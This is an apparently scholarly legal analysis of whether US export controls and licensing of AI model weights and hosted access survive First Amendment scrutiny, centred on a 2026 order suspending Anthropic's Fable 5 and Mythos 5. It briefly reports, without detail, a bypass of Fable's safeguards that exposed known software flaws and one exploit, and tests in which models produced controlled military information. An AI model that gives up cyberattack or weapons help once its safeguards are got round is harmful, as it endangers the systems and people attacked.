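*US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) points out that by 2026 most of the capable open-weight models were Chinese, including Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3. It cites a July estimate by the British government's AI Security Institute that the cyber capabilities of leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind those of the best closed ones. This estimate supports both sides of the debate over restrictions. If it is right, open models will soon have the capabilities that make today's closed models dangerous, but a rule that stopped only American developers from publishing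 weights would delay this by a few months at most.

That summer there was talk in Washington of keeping Chinese models out of the United States. Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated 24 July, opposed a ban and asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions". More than 200 companies and organisations eventually signed it, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and NVIDIA. The signatories conceded that developers cannot control weights after release, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argued that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability, and that relying on only a few closed models would create single points of failure.

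The signatories argued on grounds of competition, cost and security, and did not mention free speech. In a lawsuit, their arguments would matter mainly as evidence that a ban does more harm than the government admits.

Anthropic did not sign the letter. It said it opposed banning open-weight models, but Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) accused it of wanting to ban everything that makes them good. Other writers proposed measures short of a ban. MacCarthy's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) proposed mandatory safety testing for every model, regardless of origin. Hedlin wanted the government to make safer American open-weight models a national priority. An article on the legal website Just Security favoured judging each model separately. It argued that export controls would force developers to check every user's identity, and that a model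 only vetted users can download is no longer open.

On the other side, *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, blames American openness for part of China's progress. It describes DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, as built partly on techniques influenced by American open releases. This may be true, but developers also learn techniques from research papers, which the First Amendment clearly protects. Requiring a license to release the weights would therefore not have kept the techniques within the United States.

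Participants in this dispute often confused a ban on publishing American weights, which is an export control, with a ban on using Chinese weights in the United States. The second restricts imports and raises the right to receive information, as in the *Lamont* case about communist mail. The government's best precedent for it is *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld a law that forced TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose its American users. But the Court relied on the app's collection of personal data. A hospital that runs Kimi K3 on its own disconnected servers sends no data to China, so the government would need another reason, such as hidden flaws in the model.

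Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asks whether a ban on open-weight models could be enforced. A ban on publication would be fairly easy to enforce against an American company with an office and a reputation, but a ban on use would have to reach copies on private computers all over the country.

### What export controls can do after release

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after publication, "but only at the right chokepoints".

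A government that can't recall published weights may still be able to keep the chips needed to run them from a particular user, and the November 2026 rule on remote computing serves that purpose. The most capable open models can need millions of dollars' worth of equipment to run at full capacity, according to Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*. Restricting hardware won't work for every model, though, because some open-weight models are small enough to run on a personal device, as Hedlin notes, and developers keep making small models more capable.

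BIS could also control the private models that companies make from open weights, as the January 2025 rule would have done above a certain amount of extra training. It could restrict expert help too. An American engineer who adapts a public model for a foreign army's weapons is doing much the same thing Edler did for the French firm, even though anyone can download the model.

These controls are easier to defend in court than a limit on publication, because they apply to shipments and services for particular users and leave everyone free to post and read. But in practice they do little to stop a small group from misusing a public model on equipment it already owns, which is the danger that most worries people who want to restrict open weights.

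### What Freedman requires of a licensing scheme

In 1962 Ronald Freedman showed the film *Revenge at Daybreak* at his Baltimore theatre without first submitting it to Maryland's board of censors. The state admitted that the board would have approved the film, but convicted him anyway. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) because Maryland set no deadline for its censors, left it to the exhibitor to appeal, and did not guarantee a prompt court ruling. In practice a censor's refusal could be final, since few exhibitors would fight for months over one film.

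The Court therefore allowed states to license films in advance only if officials decide quickly, go to court themselves to prove that the law doesn't protect a film they want to forbid, and get a prompt ruling. Later cases indicated roughly how long these steps could take. In *Teitel Film v. Cusack* (1968), the Court rejected a Chicago scheme that gave officials 50 to 57 days before they had to go to court. In *United States v. Thirty-Seven Photographs* (1971), it upheld a customs law on obscene imports by interpreting it to require officials to start a case within 14 days and the judge to decide it within 60 more.

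An ordinary export licence comes nowhere near this standard, and has much the same defects that Judge Fletcher's panel found in the encryption rules.

Her ruling predates *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), which helps the government. In that case, a group that campaigned for legal marijuana objected that Chicago's permit system for park events lacked the *Freedman* safeguards. The Supreme Court unanimously held that a content-neutral permit rule doesn't need them, although it does need clear standards and a way to challenge decisions in court. Government lawyers would argue that a rule on weights is also content-neutral, because officials care about what a model can do, not the opinions in its output.

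But the comparison with parks is weak. Chicago required permits for football games and large picnics as well as protests, because two crowds can't use the same lawn at once. A licence for posting weights would apply only to people who want to publish something, and the government would decide whether they could publish it at all. A court that accepts that posting weights is speech should therefore require the full *Freedman* safeguards, but the developer can't demand any of them if the court decides that it isn't speech.

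### Newspapers and a hydrogen bomb

A government can also ask a judge for an order to stop a single publication. In 1971, the Supreme Court refused to allow such an order against publication of the Pentagon Papers, a history of the Vietnam War. It ruled 6 to 3, within 17 days of the first article in *The New York Times*. The majority's shared opinion is a few sentences long, and each of the nine justices also wrote a separate opinion.

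Justice William Brennan would have allowed an order blocking publication only on proof that it would inevitably, directly and immediately cause a disaster comparable to endangering a troopship already at sea. Justice Potter Stewart asked whether publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". Releasing weights can cause irreparable damage, since nobody can recall them. Proving that the damage would be direct and immediate is much harder, because it depends on someone choosing to misuse the model. Under Brennan's test, the government could block almost no releases.

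Several justices also stressed that no statute authorised the order the government wanted. Bills like the ENFORCE Act therefore matter, because a judge is more likely to accept a restriction if Congress has described the danger and authorised court orders to prevent it.

A statute of that sort, the Atomic Energy Act, helped the government in *United States v. The Progressive* (1979). The Act restricts information about the design of nuclear weapons, even if a private citizen develops it independently, and lets the government ask a court to stop its disclosure. *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin political magazine, planned to print an article by Howard Morland, a freelance writer who had worked out the main principle of the hydrogen bomb from public sources, interviews and tours of weapons plants.

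Judge Robert Warren issued the order in March 1979. He found that the article might help a medium-sized country develop a bomb faster, though he did not think it would let anyone build one at home. He reasoned that wrongly ruling against the magazine would delay an article, while wrongly ruling against the government might contribute to nuclear war. The Fifth Circuit later reasoned in much the same way about Defense Distributed's gun files, weighing a delay in publication against a release that could not be undone.

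The order lasted about six months. In September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped its case, and *The Progressive* ran the article in November. No appeals court decided whether Warren was right.

The case partly supports the government. Morland's article was words and diagrams for people to read, and a judge still blocked it because it might speed up someone else's weapons programme. Weights have a weaker claim to protection than the article did, and government experts could test how much a model would help such a programme. But the case ended after someone else published equivalent information, which meant an order against one publisher no longer served a purpose. A developer today could make the same argument by pointing to Chinese models that anyone can download.

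In both cases, the government also had to go to court over one particular text and justify its request. It could do the same for a single dangerous model without making every developer apply for a licence, but it would struggle to find out in time. Newspapers had already begun printing the Pentagon Papers when the government sued, and a weights file can be on thousands of computers within an hour.

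### A scheme that would fail, and one that might pass

Vagle's advice to build First Amendment protections into any licensing scheme for weights is sensible, because they could help the scheme survive a ruling that publishing weights is speech. A court would probably strike down a scheme that lacked them once a sympathetic plaintiff sued. The protections would also burden the government, since its officials would have to finish their tests on time and prove their conclusions to a judge.

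The left column below shows what would result if BIS deleted the exclusion for weights and applied its usual procedures. The right column shows a scheme that Congress might write to follow *Freedman*.

| Feature | Would probably fail | Might pass |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Every model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Models that can carry out listed kinds of cyberattack without expert help, and do so clearly better than any model already public |
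| Ground for refusal | Release would be contrary to "national security and foreign policy interests" | Release would probably cause serious harm of a kind the statute names |
| Time for officials to decide | No firm limit | 30 days, after which the developer may publish |
| Who goes to court | The developer, if a court will hear the case at all | The government, which must prove its case |
| Time for the judge to decide | No limit | 60 days |
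| Papers, source code and test results | Officials may hold these up too | Free to publish at any time |

Under the scheme on the right, a company that gave notice on 1 March would know by 31 March whether the government objected. If it objected, a judge would have to rule by 30 May. The government's 30 days to object is twice what customs officers got in 1971, but much shorter than the period that made Chicago's film scheme unconstitutional. BIS could not create the whole scheme alone, because an agency can set deadlines for itself but not for the courts.

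A law that covers models above a set amount of training compute is easy to defend as neutral, but compute is a poor guide to danger. A limit based on ability fits the danger better but requires officials to examine what the model produces. Judge Tatel's reasoning in *Green* would help the government defend such a limit for cyberattacks, because officials would be looking at what the model does to other computers. It would help less with biological weapons. The fear there is that the model will explain something to a person who then acts on it, so the law would be aimed at the content of information, as the order against *The Progressive* was.

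Some safety researchers would object that 30 days is too short. A hurried test may miss an ability that users discover a month later, and by then nobody can undo the release. Congress could start the 30 days only when the developer gives government testers full access, and a developer could offer that access before training ends. But if officials could delay a release until they felt sure the model was safe, the review would effectively have no deadline.

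Congress could also require developers to notify the government without needing its permission to publish, as the encryption rules have done since 2000. A duty to report test results a few weeks before release would give officials time to ask a court to stop the release of an exceptional model. This would briefly delay publication and compel some disclosure, but no official could refuse permission. MacCarthy's mandatory testing could work this way, but if developers had to *pass* the test before publishing, it would in effect be a licence requirement.

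Secrecy would make any of these schemes worse, because a standard that nobody outside the government can read can't limit what officials do. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described the Trump administration's unreleased federal AI framework as a de facto licensing system for models. Outsiders did not know which models it covered. If officials used such a framework to discourage an open release, they could not defend it just by calling it informal. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had no power to ban books, but it sent distributors lists of titles it found objectionable, and police officers followed up with visits. The Supreme Court treated this as an unlawful system of prior restraints.

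### China's licence for open releases

China's proposed export controls on AI exclude technology that has already entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. In Announcement No. 48 of 16 October 2026, China's Commerce Ministry (2026) and the science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's list of those whose export is banned or requires permission. Twenty-three of them concern AI, including large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing.

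That exclusion resembles the American one, but it leaves open what happens when a company wants to publish something for the first time. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (Xie and Huang, 2026), an article on the planned revision from the state news agency Xinhua, reports that a ministry spokesperson addressed this the same day. The spokesperson said that open-sourcing a listed AI technology would count as an export but would qualify for automatic licensing, so developers could release it almost as soon as they filed.

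The spokesperson's answers treat other ways of reaching foreign users differently:

- Installing a restricted model on servers abroad is an export, although a company using its own cloud there may get an automatic licence.
- Letting foreigners use the model through an app, a website or a programming interface is not an export of the model.
- Running a lightweight version on a user's own device is not an export of the model either.

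Presumably, no licence would be available for the 14 technologies on the proposed prohibited list, which include the use of AI to generate and mutate malicious code. AI-assisted discovery of software flaws is among the 26 technologies that would need permission. In August, Webster thought it entirely possible that cyber threats to Chinese interests would eventually push Beijing towards more control of open models, and the draft list is consistent with that view.

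Effective immediately and until the revised list comes into force, exporters of the 40 technologies must register with the Commerce Ministry before they transfer ownership abroad, license a technology for use abroad, or let a foreign party take control of the technology's owner. The duty covers exports already under way on 16 October. Exporters must state the recipient, destination, intended use and expected price. A public download has no single recipient, destination or price, so these requirements suit private deals much better than open releases. But an open-source licence allows use abroad, and the ministry reserved the power to require registration in other situations.

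Public comments closed on 15 November. The spokesperson said that most AI technology would remain free to export and that the revision was not aimed at any particular country.

The Chinese draft, unlike the American rules, requires a licence to publish a restricted technology, though officials have promised to grant it. An American court might find even an automatic licence troubling, because officials who record every release can later start refusing licences. Chinese courts have no power to strike down such a rule for restricting speech. According to Webster, the Chinese government can already stop companies from releasing weights, by legal or other means, and has so far let them release the leading models.

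China's licensing policy also affects the legal argument in the United States. Developers who object to US limits on publishing weights can now argue that a ban would achieve little while comparable Chinese models are free to download. If China stopped granting licences automatically, that argument would be much weaker, and American judges would have to take the government's fears about open weights more seriously.

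## Is access to a hosted model an export, and is it speech?

In act (f), a foreign customer uses the model while the weights stay on the company's server in California. For years the Commerce Department told companies that such use was not an export. In June 2026 it issued an order treating remote use as an export, and two of the world's most capable AI models went offline for eighteen days. The Department withdrew the order, apparently before any court had ruled on it. Under the existing rules, the Department was probably wrong to treat all access as an export, though it has a better argument that some of a model's answers are exports. A ban on access can also burden First Amendment rights, mainly those of people inside the United States.

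### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June. *US Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Fable 5 Worldwide* (Harvey, 2026) reports that it was the first model in the company's "Mythos class" that ordinary customers could use. Mythos 5 had the same underlying abilities but fewer safeguards, so Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations. A week before the launch, President Trump had signed an executive order inviting developers to show the government their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The law firm HSF Kramer notes that the order expressly created no licensing requirement, and that Anthropic had given officials an early look at Fable.

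On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He wrote that, until further notice, the company needed a licence to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties.

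Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so that evening it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models kept running. Britain's AI Security Institute lost access while still testing the two models, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

Lutnick relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June he exempted more than 100 American companies and agencies, allowing them to use Mythos 5 and share it with their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees could use it again. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that this second letter did not mention Fable. On 30 June he lifted the requirement for both models, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) records that access returned the next day.

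In return, Anthropic promised to look for and address security risks, work with the government on releasing future models, and report malicious use. Lutnick wrote that he could restore the controls if the company broke these promises or circumstances changed, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

### What was the order for?

Lutnick gave no reason in his first letter, and the two sides have since given different reasons. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown officials how to bypass Fable's safeguards. Press reports identified the partner as Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said the bypass could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw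 the model.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a narrow bypass of the model's safeguards that let it find a few minor, already known software flaws. The company said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without any bypass, and that no tester had found a general way around Fable's safeguards. The law firm Steptoe adds that in one case the model also showed how to exploit a flaw.

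These accounts disagree more about how much the bypass mattered than about what happened. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, describes two tests for whether a model needs controls. Officials can ask whether it adds to what an adversary could already do with other tools, or they can restrict it for having a dangerous ability, even if other models have the same one. Anthropic's defence depends on the first test. The second is easier to apply and reduces the risk of acting too late, but it would justify controls on nearly every leading model, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict others with comparable abilities.

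Hoefer also mentions a single-source report that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and that officials feared the group would copy the model by distillation. Anthropic says officials never raised this with the company. Semafor separately reported American concern that Anthropic had given Mythos to a partner with close ties to China. There is little evidence for this explanation for the order, but it would have provided the strongest legal basis, because one of the provisions Lutnick cited concerns foreign military intelligence.

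### The two powers Lutnick cited

Lutnick relied on two provisions, described in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), is part of the Export Control Reform Act and authorises interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. The second, section 744.22(b) of the EAR, lets BIS send an is-informed letter when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to a "military-intelligence end use" or "end user" in certain countries, including China and Russia.

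On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives wrote to Lutnick (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026) to ask whether his department had consulted other agencies and notified the public, as section 4817 requires, before it identified the models as an emerging technology. The government could answer that Congress allowed *interim* controls so that officials could act before a slow process ended. That answer is plausible for an emergency, but it would be less so if the controls had lasted a year.

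The second provision fits the order badly. A risk that Chinese military intelligence will use Fable is a reason to deny it access, but the letter also required a licence for ordinary users in countries such as Norway. Mayer Brown accepts that public reports of the models' hacking abilities gave BIS some basis for finding a risk, but calls the worldwide requirement unprecedented. The government's best reply is that nobody can tell from an online account whether the user is a spy. But a spy can also pose as an American, and the letter didn't require Anthropic to cut off Americans.

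Section 744.6 of the EAR would have suited a hosted service better. It restricts what Americans may do to support certain foreign activities and users, including military-intelligence agencies, and it can apply even if they export nothing. BIS could have used it to forbid Anthropic from serving particular customers, but not from serving foreigners altogether.

### What leaves the server?

Neither of the provisions Lutnick cited makes something an export if it isn't one already. Suppose a customer in São Paulo asks the California company's model to summarise a contract. Her prompt goes to a server in California, which runs it through the weights and sends back a page of text. The weights, the architecture and the program that runs them stay in California.

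The company's weights are subject to the EAR, so a licence requirement can apply to them. But the weights have not moved, and using someone else's computer is a service, not one of the "items" (commodities, software and technology) whose export the EAR regulates.

BIS concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to the EAR. It issued another opinion on cloud services in 2011 and reaffirmed its position in 2014. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, BIS did not consider it an export to let foreigners remotely use software on an American server, provided they could not download it and did not receive any code, licence key or controlled technology. Mayer Brown reports that all three opinions were still on BIS's website at the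 end of June 2026.

An agency may change how it interprets its rules. But companies had planned around these opinions for years, and Lutnick imposed the opposite interpretation on one company by letter, without explanation, on a Friday evening. HSF Kramer says the Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply.

To restrict access by foreign users inside the United States, the government must rely on the deemed-export rule, which covers only a "release" of technology or source code. According to Harvard Law Review, BIS explained in 2016 that a release has to reveal something, so briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and neither is "theoretical or potential access" to technology. A foreign student in California who chats with Fable sees none of its weights, so on this reading the government had no power to require a licence for her. The order had a stronger legal basis for some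 of Anthropic's own staff, such as engineers who work directly with the weights.

Harvard Law Review also considers whether Anthropic could have relied on the published exclusion, since millions of people were using Fable. It probably couldn't, because its customers could use the model but could not obtain a copy or pass one on.

### Could distillation turn access into a release?

The government might argue that giving a rival enough access to a hosted model amounts to releasing the model itself, because the rival can use the model's answers to train its own, a technique called distillation. Anthropic has complained that Chinese developers such as DeepSeek copied its models' abilities in this way.

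Harvard Law Review compares distilling a model through chat to reverse-engineering object code. A skilled person can slowly and imperfectly reconstruct something like the source code from object code, yet BIS does not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make a chat with a model a release of its weights.

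The comparison is helpful but inconclusive. BIS excluded object code from the rules for deemed exports, but sending object code abroad is still an export. If weights are technology, as BIS assumed when it created ECCN 4E091, the exclusion doesn't cover them.

A better objection is that distillation copies what a model can do without revealing how it does it. The new model has its own weights, and its makers may never learn any of the original's. Similarly, a brewer who tastes a rival's beer often enough may learn to make one very like it without seeing the recipe.

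The argument also applies to too few users to justify the order. Distillation requires querying a model in bulk, usually from many coordinated accounts, and the São Paulo customer with her contract isn't doing that. If officials were worried about copying, they could have required a licence only above some volume of use, or only for customers BIS had named. Such limits might not stop a determined rival.

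### When the answer itself is the export

A different theory avoids most of these problems by treating the model's answers as the possible export. The customer never receives the model, but the answers she receives can contain technology that export law controls. The old cloud opinions are consistent with this theory because they protected remote use only if the foreign user received no controlled technology.

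Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* makes the fullest case that export controls can cover a model's outputs. Information can count as technology under the EAR whether a person or a machine wrote it. If an engineer would need a licence to email a design to a foreign firm, a company whose model generates the same design for that firm should need one too.

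The Law Reform Institute tested whether this could happen in practice. With an expert in the weapons-export rules, it questioned public models from four leading American developers about several kinds of military equipment. Every model produced information that the rules would probably control in at least one category. The testers asked plainly and did not try to get round any safeguards. They did not build anything to check whether the answers were correct, so the test does not show how reliable the answers are.

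Just Security argues that the exporter in such a case is the company that runs the model, because it decides who gets access and what safeguards to install. Civil penalties under export law don't depend on intent, so a company could be liable even if a user tricked the model. Much of what models produce is already public and therefore outside the rules, but a model can combine scattered facts into guidance that nobody has published, and a private answer to one user is not itself a publication.

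Compliance would be very hard. The same answer might need no licence if the user is a Canadian in Canada, count as a deemed export if the user is a South African in Texas, and be forbidden if the user is a Russian in Moscow. The model can't verify the user's nationality or location. It may also answer millions of questions a day, when lawyers can spend hours deciding whether one document is controlled.

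Rozenshtein thinks the government clearly wanted to control answers that could help with cyberattacks, and that the EAR's definition of technology arguably covers them. The EAR lists technology for developing "intrusion software" but exempts information shared to disclose flaws or respond to an attack. So the controls might cover an answer given to an attacker but not a similar answer that helps a hospital repair its own system.

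This theory has sound support in the regulations, but it doesn't justify what Lutnick did. He required a licence for the models rather than for any kind of answer, and did not identify a controlled item that the answers would help someone develop. Harvard Law Review adds that answers nobody has yet requested are only potential technology, and BIS has said that potential access is not a release.

The theory also makes the First Amendment problem explicit, because a rule that controls a model's answers for what they explain to a reader is much closer to a rule about speech than one that controls a file for what a machine does with it. The Ninth Circuit's decision in *Mak*, which concerned an engineer's naval documents, suggests that a narrow rule on military technology could survive. It gives little support to a ban that also blocks unrelated uses, such as summarising contracts.

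### Whose rights does a ban on access affect?

The June order affected people with very different claims:

| Who lost access | Did the order cover them? | Possible First Amendment claim |
|---|---|---|
| A customer in São Paulo | Yes | None, as a foreigner abroad |
| A Brazilian student in California | Yes | A right to receive information and to use a tool for her own expression |
| An American novelist | No, but Anthropic shut out everyone | The same right, if a court holds the order responsible |
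| Anthropic | Yes, as the company that needed the licence | A right to speak through the model's answers, which is hard to establish because nobody at the company wrote or chose them |

The student has the best claim because she lives in the United States, where the First Amendment protects her, and the order cut her off directly. In *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), the Supreme Court struck down a law that barred registered sex offenders from social media sites. The state had a serious reason for the law, but the law closed off a major source of news and conversation to people who were using it lawfully. A lawyer for the student would argue that a leading language model is also such a source, and that the order closed it off to her in the same way.

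The government could point out that North Carolina had barred people from a whole class of websites, whereas the student lost two models for eighteen days and could still use Anthropic's others, or a competitor's. That is a strong answer for most purposes, since a student who needed help with an essay lost very little. It is weaker for a researcher studying Fable itself, or for a security team that needed the best available model to find flaws before attackers did. EFF cites an open letter in which security experts complained about this problem.

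For the American novelist, the dispute is over whether the order caused her to lose access. Lutnick's letter did not bar Anthropic from serving her, so the government would say that the company chose to shut her out. But Anthropic could not have obeyed the letter that evening without shutting her out, and officials left the requirement in place after seeing the result. A court would probably treat her loss of access as an effect of the order, though an incidental one.

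A similar order may have a different effect next time. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic has changed its privacy policy so that it can collect information about users' citizenship. That would let it keep serving Americans, but only if they prove who they are. In *Bernstein*, Judge Fletcher suggested that controls on encryption might threaten anonymous speech, and requiring people to prove their citizenship before using a chatbot raises a similar worry.

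### Informational materials

If export law is a poor fit for hosted access, the government might turn to sanctions, which can cover services as well as items. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the President restrict many kinds of dealings with foreigners after declaring an emergency, and the Treasury Department uses it to run most American sanctions. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already restrict some cloud services, according to the Harvard Law Review.

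But Congress limited this power in 1988 with the Berman Amendment. The President may not use IEEPA to regulate, even indirectly, imports or exports of "informational materials", such as books, films and photographs. Congress later extended the protection to any format. Americans can therefore sell novels even to countries with which most other trade is banned.

The Treasury applies the exemption for informational materials only to works that already exist when the deal takes place, so a novel that a foreign customer commissions may not qualify. A model's answers look like informational materials, since they consist of text and images, but on that reading most of them would fall outside the exemption because the model writes them only when somebody asks. The weights do exist beforehand, but the customer doesn't receive them.

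The amendment's text restricts only IEEPA, and Harvard Law Review describes it as a limit on sanctions law that the EAR lacks. But the Export Control Reform Act now carries the exemption over into export law, so a challenger could also try the argument against an export order. The challenger would face the same difficulty with answers that do not yet exist.

### Was the order a punishment?

Even if the government may restrict access to a model, it may not do so to punish the developer's opinions. By June Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon's blacklisting in court. Judge Rita Lin ruled against the blacklisting in August, writing that the government had acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District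 Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) calls the government's supporting record "slim".

Her ruling did not concern the June export order. In Anthropic's parallel case over the blacklisting, however, a divided panel of the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September, holding that the Pentagon was justified in citing national security, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*.

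Some evidence suggests that the export order was also retaliation. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated it, writing that every day proved the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. EFF stresses that officials did not restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. But Amazon and other companies had warned the government about a specific weakness, and officials lifted the order within three weeks. That month the government also asked OpenAI, which had no comparable quarrel with the Pentagon, to restrict its new model GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Steptoe reports that even Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who served in the Trump administration, was unsure of the motive.

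The government could win a retaliation case even if some officials were angry. Under *Mt. Healthy v. Doyle* (1977), it prevails if it shows it would have done the same anyway. A central question would therefore be how serious the bypass was, which is disputed. If it was as grave as Sacks says, the bypass is enough to explain the order. If other public models could do the same things, a court would want to know why the government singled out the company it was already fighting.

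Anthropic never asked a court to decide. It complied, negotiated and got its models back.

### Legion LegalTech's lawsuit

On 23 June, a customer sued in the federal district court in Washington to have the order set aside. The customer, Legion LegalTech of San Jose, California, makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers. It had built its product on Fable 5, and some of its developers are Canadians who work in Canada. It told the judge that the harm was "immediate, irreparable, and existential" because rivals would pull ahead while it waited. Anthropic was not a party to the suit.

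Legion argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and IEEPA and had violated the Administrative Procedure Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Harvard Law Review notes that the complaint also invoked the protection for informational materials. Legion's strongest argument was probably that remote use is not an export. Its weakest was the Administrative Procedure Act claim, because Congress has barred most such suits over export controls. A plaintiff who can't sue under that Act has to show that officials plainly exceeded the statute, which is much harder than showing that they explained their decision badly.

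The order was no longer in effect seven days after Legion sued, and no court appears to have ruled on Legion's claims. Courts usually dismiss a case as moot once the plaintiff has what it asked for, and Legion regained access to Fable on 1 July.

Legion could have cited *FBI v. Fikre* (2024) to argue that its case should continue. In *Fikre*, the government removed a man from its No Fly List after he sued, then asked the courts to dismiss his case. The Supreme Court unanimously refused because the government had not shown that it wouldn't put him back on the list. Lutnick had expressly kept the power to restore the controls. But a judge could distinguish the two cases, because Lutnick's promise to Anthropic depended on the company's conduct and Legion could only guess whether a new order would come.

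### Where the law stands now

In January 2026, five months before the order, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act. The bill would amend the Export Control Reform Act so that BIS could regulate foreigners' remote access to items subject to the EAR. It was pending at the end of June, and the Senate does not appear to have passed it since.

Critics of the June order treat the bill as evidence that BIS lacks this power, since Congress would not need to grant a power BIS already had. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators also pass bills to remove doubt, and a bill passed by one chamber is not yet law. Two weeks after Lutnick's letter, two other House members still described rented access to chips as a gap in the controls. They introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would allow cloud companies to report suspected misuse voluntarily, according to IANS's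 *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026).

If the Senate passed the Remote Access Security Act, an order like the one in June would have a much firmer statutory basis, at least if a court accepted that using a model counts as accessing its weights or software. Such an order would still raise the same First Amendment questions.

BIS has not issued a general rule on access to models. Its November 2026 rule addresses remote access to "chips and servers" (BIS 2026). It regulates that access through licences to ship the chips, which are plainly items, and does not declare remote access an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* concludes that this narrows the agency's old position on cloud services without fully reversing it. Morrison Foerster warns that BIS also made contestable claims in the rule about whether past remote-access arrangements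 were legal.

BIS can attach conditions to a chip when it leaves the country, but this method does not carry over easily to hosted models, which never leave. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could set a general rule by publishing a temporary entry on the control list that describes which abilities cause concern. That would tell every developer what the standard was, but it would not address the objection that answering a prompt exports nothing on the list.

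Officials have said they would use the power again. In an interview reported on 19 October, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, agreed that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line, citing the old limits on encryption as a precedent. He said Anthropic refused to pull back a model with a known weakness and was under export controls within two hours (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*).

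His remarks would help the next plaintiff. They make a new order look likely enough to sue over. He also describes its purpose as securing a company's cooperation, whereas the Export Control Reform Act permits controls only as far as national security and foreign policy require. A government lawyer would reply that refusing to fix a dangerous product is a security problem. That argument may be right for a weakness in a model's safeguards, but it would not cover a company that had merely declined to let the Pentagon use its model for surveillance.

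## Would a control on weights survive judicial scrutiny?

Even if a court decides that a control on weights burdens speech, the government can still win by showing that it has a good enough reason and that the control fits that reason. The outcome would differ for three kinds of control:

- a security duty, which makes developers of the most capable closed models protect the weights from theft;
- a transfer licence, which a developer needs before sending closed weights abroad;
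- a publication licence, which a developer needs before posting weights whose abilities pass a set threshold.

The security duty would almost certainly survive, and the transfer licence probably would, at least for ordinary sales. The publication licence is in real doubt, and whether it survives would depend mostly on how much a release adds to what people can already download.

### How far judges defer on national security

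The plaintiffs in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) wanted to teach the PKK, a Kurdish armed group on the State Department's terrorist list, how to settle disputes peacefully under international law and petition the United Nations. The government argued that the *O'Brien* test applied because its ban on material support regulated only conduct. The Supreme Court disagreed because whether the plaintiffs broke the law depended on what they said. They could pass on general knowledge, but teaching the group a specific skill was a crime. Cole (2013), who had argued the case for the plaintiffs, was surprised that they still lost, since the government had not claimed that the law could pass a stricter test.

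The plaintiffs in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* lost 6 to 3 because the majority accepted the government's prediction of harm. Congress had found that any contribution to foreign terrorist groups helps their violence, and a State Department official had said much the same in a sworn statement. The majority reasoned that the PKK, for example, might use peace talks to buy time for new attacks. It faulted the dissenters for demanding hard proof that the plaintiffs' teaching would support terrorism. In national security and foreign affairs, it wrote, the government must often rely on "informed judgment rather than concrete evidence".

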